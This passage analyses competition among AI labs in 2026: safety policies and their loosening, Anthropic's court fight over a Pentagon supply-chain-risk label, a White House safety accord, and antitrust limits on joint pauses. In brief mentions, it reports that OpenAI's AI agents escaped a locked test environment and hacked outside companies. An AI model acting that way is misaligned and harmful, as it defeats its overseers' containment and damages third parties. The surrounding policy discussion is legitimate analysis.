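This reasoning is sound for a single lab. If a would-be poisoner can get nearly the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's filter prevents very little and still annoys the vaccine student. But it causes problems when several labs reason this way. Suppose three labs have strict virus filters and a fourth releases an equally capable model with almost none. Each of the three can relax its filter to just above the fourth lab's level and meet all four conditions. If the fourth lab later tightens its filter, the other three will have the weakest filters, and the first of them to restore its strict filter will lose customers to the other two.

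Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with a promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

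Anthropic argued that if one careful lab paused alone, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not achieve the strongest security measures without help.

The revised policy comes close to stating the argument from market power, since Anthropic promises to hold back when it has a lead. But a lead is much less than dominance, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. In June its head of product management said Fable 5 was well ahead of other frontier models, and Anthropic released it with filters. Anthropic could argue that the filters made the risk acceptable, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the policy had required a delay.

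OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter doesn't define a value-aligned project or what counts as close, so OpenAI may never have to keep this promise.

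### Necessity or excuse

These conditions might exist because a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic's behaviour fits this fairly well. It dropped its promise to pause development, the commitment that would have set it back most against rivals, but kept its biology filter for weeks after OpenAI released a strong competitor.

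On the less charitable reading, labs use competition as an excuse. Each leading lab is one of the rivals the others point to, so each can blame the race while helping to cause it. Competition also explains some failures better than others. Basu (2026) says in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Haste may have been the reason, but listening to its own security staff sets a lab back much less than pausing for a year.

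Both readings are probably partly right. A lab can sincerely believe that it would lose too much by holding back alone, and still be too quick to conclude that it is time to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to announce any relaxation helps a little, because critics can then check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as OpenAI says. It would help more if somebody outside the company had to agree to the relaxation.

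### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published its weaker policy on pauses, it was also under pressure to drop a different restriction. The Pentagon was buying Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for defense secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

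The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. An ordinary customer would only have cancelled the contract. The order calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim". Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

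Rivals were ready to take the work. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days earlier, and within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified networks. Altman said that OpenAI's contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract allowed all lawful uses, so its limits depended more on existing law than Anthropic's did. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

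Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | District court, California | Blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Set aside the first designation |
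| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The Washington court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law covers what a company does to its product, whatever its motives. Anthropic denied having a remote switch that could turn Claude off. The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

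This reasoning applies to every lab that sells a closed model, since any of them can impose a safety change by changing what the next version refuses to do. In her dissent, Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law covered sabotage and deceit, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how its product is used.

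The designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

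Market power protects a lab from customers who might leave, but it gives much less protection from a customer that can also issue orders, and it makes the lab a more attractive target for those orders. The Pentagon could make what the court called a "clean break" with Anthropic because other labs were willing to replace Claude. Even so, it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so replacing it was not easy. If no other model could have done the work, Hegseth would have had less to gain from excluding Anthropic but more reason to compel it. During the dispute he also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production in the name of national defence.

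### Whether customers rewarded the refusal

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. On 28 February Claude topped the chart of free iPhone apps in the United States. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 51 per cent that day, and that almost four times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before.

These figures cover a few days and don't show how many people stayed. Downloading a free app, like joining NovelAI's chat server, takes little commitment. A service with hundreds of millions of users can also lose four times as many people as usual in a day without much harm.

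Ramp's data cover a longer period, though only for businesses. The share paying Anthropic rose by 5 percentage points between October and January, then by 11 points between January and March. Customers could have been rewarding Anthropic for refusing, but better coding tools could explain the acceleration just as well, and the share was already growing quickly before the dispute. The share paying OpenAI fell by less than one point between January and March. So there is no reliable evidence of a lasting shift, though customers clearly did not punish Anthropic. By September, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

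Even a large, lasting shift of users to Claude would not show that users reward unpopular safety changes. Anthropic's two limits inconvenienced only one buyer. A novelist who moved to Claude in protest gave up nothing, because she had no plans to use it for surveillance, and if she was American, the limits protected her. A virus filter, however, restricts the vaccine student's own use of the model.

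### Whether rivals copy a safer lab

Anthropic has long argued that a lab can start a "race to the top". If one successful company adopts a safety measure, customers, employees and governments will ask its competitors why they haven't, and the competitors will copy it. A lab with close rivals could then improve the whole industry without dominating it.

The safety policies themselves are the best-documented example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar one in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Anthropic's example was only partly responsible, because the British government had also been asking labs for these policies. The other labs also risked little by copying Anthropic. A published policy impresses regulators and drives away few customers, at least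 until it requires the lab to do something painful, such as the pause that Anthropic later dropped.

An earlier attempt at restraint failed. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, having lost the chance to be first. No other lab copied its restraint, which few outsiders knew about and which would have meant giving up the same head start.

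Clearinghouse lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity to support Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, but OpenAI itself took the contract. A safer lab may influence its rivals mainly through their staff, who are hard to replace and don't bear the cost of lost sales. Measures that please employees and annoy few customers should therefore spread most easily. A broad virus filter pleases some employees but annoys a valuable group of customers, so it is less likely to spread this way.

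### A rule for every lab

If restraint puts one lab at a disadvantage and rivals won't copy it, the remaining alternative to market dominance is a rule that applies to all labs. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week later.

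The statement was more modest than some headlines about it. Its signatories asked only for help building the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as worded in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary. The signatories were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

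*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories saved on the first day, shows 1,134 names. Almost half (533) worked for Anthropic, the lab that had already called for a pause, while 330 worked for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Across the whole list, 267 people signed anonymously. But the signatories include chief scientists and other senior staff from several competing labs. They could have argued for slowing down inside their companies, and many probably had. Their joint appeal to the government suggests they did not think that would be enough.

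The government's answer came on 29 September. At the White House, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of protection:

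- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

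For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Gan notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. A lab that ignores it risks embarrassment, whereas New York's garages risked losing their licences. The accord also seems to leave each lab to decide how strict its controls should be. One lab could block almost every question about viruses while another blocked only requests for step-by-step weapons recipes. If both filters worked as intended, both labs could pass their audits, and the student would still have a reason to switch to the more lenient one.

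Still, outside audits could expose a lab whose filter doesn't work, and the regular meetings might produce the common standard the accord lacks. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### Antitrust law and agreements among labs

Labs could also agree on a standard without waiting for the government, but agreements between competitors risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

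The risk of an agreement depends on what the labs agree to do. Testing each other's models or sharing accident reports is less risky because each lab remains free to sell what it likes. The labs have been cautious even about this. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models they had already released, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

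A joint pause is much riskier legally. If tests showed that a new model could design viruses, all the leading labs might agree to stop training similar models until they had better safeguards. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which the Sherman Act is meant to prevent. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead could raise the same problem, because the rival would presumably have to agree.

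A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, and competitors can't defend it by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

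An agreement to use the same virus filter is probably legally riskier than joint testing but less risky than a pause. The labs could describe it as a technical standard, like the published standards that replaced AT&T's ban on attachments, but it would also be an agreement not to sell biologists something they want. Labs can avoid the legal risk if each decides alone. If OpenAI sees that Anthropic's model refuses a question and chooses to refuse it too, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. A law requiring the filter would also avoid the risk, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for such a law.

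In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Such statements may fall well short of proving an agreement, but plaintiffs can still use a lab's public call for restraint as evidence against it.

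Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could extend an existing law on joint research, which already requires courts to judge many collaborations under the more lenient rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple damages. That law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The antitrust agencies could act more quickly by replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or by reviewing particular proposals in advance.

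### Who would gain

Critics suspect the labs of wanting protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In March, Felstead hoped that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, might favour new guidelines, because Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions.

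The suspicion is reasonable. A leading lab can charge high prices for its newest abilities only until others catch up, which takes open-weight models about six months. If every developer had to stop for a year, the leader would keep its advantage, and could charge for it, for another year. Rules with a high fixed cost, such as an expensive annual audit, also burden small labs more than large ones.

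However, who gains from such rules depends on which labs they bind. If only the leading labs had to stop for that year, open-weight developers would catch up after six months, so a leading lab that supported the rule would be hard to accuse of self-interest. A rule requiring filters on every model above a certain level of ability would spare a start-up with a weak model and bind Anthropic and OpenAI first. But it would also have to cover capable open-weight models, whose makers cannot enforce a filter after release. It could therefore amount to a ban on releasing some of those models, which would benefit closed labs. Anthropic insists that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

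A rule can also be good even if a lab profits from it. Mastercard and Visa gained from chip readers, which reduced counterfeiting. But a lab's profit is a reason to have someone else write the rule and to grant only as much antitrust protection as the rule needs. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If he is right, labs could start with shared testing and published standards now, and they would need a much stronger justification for a broad exemption to slow development together.
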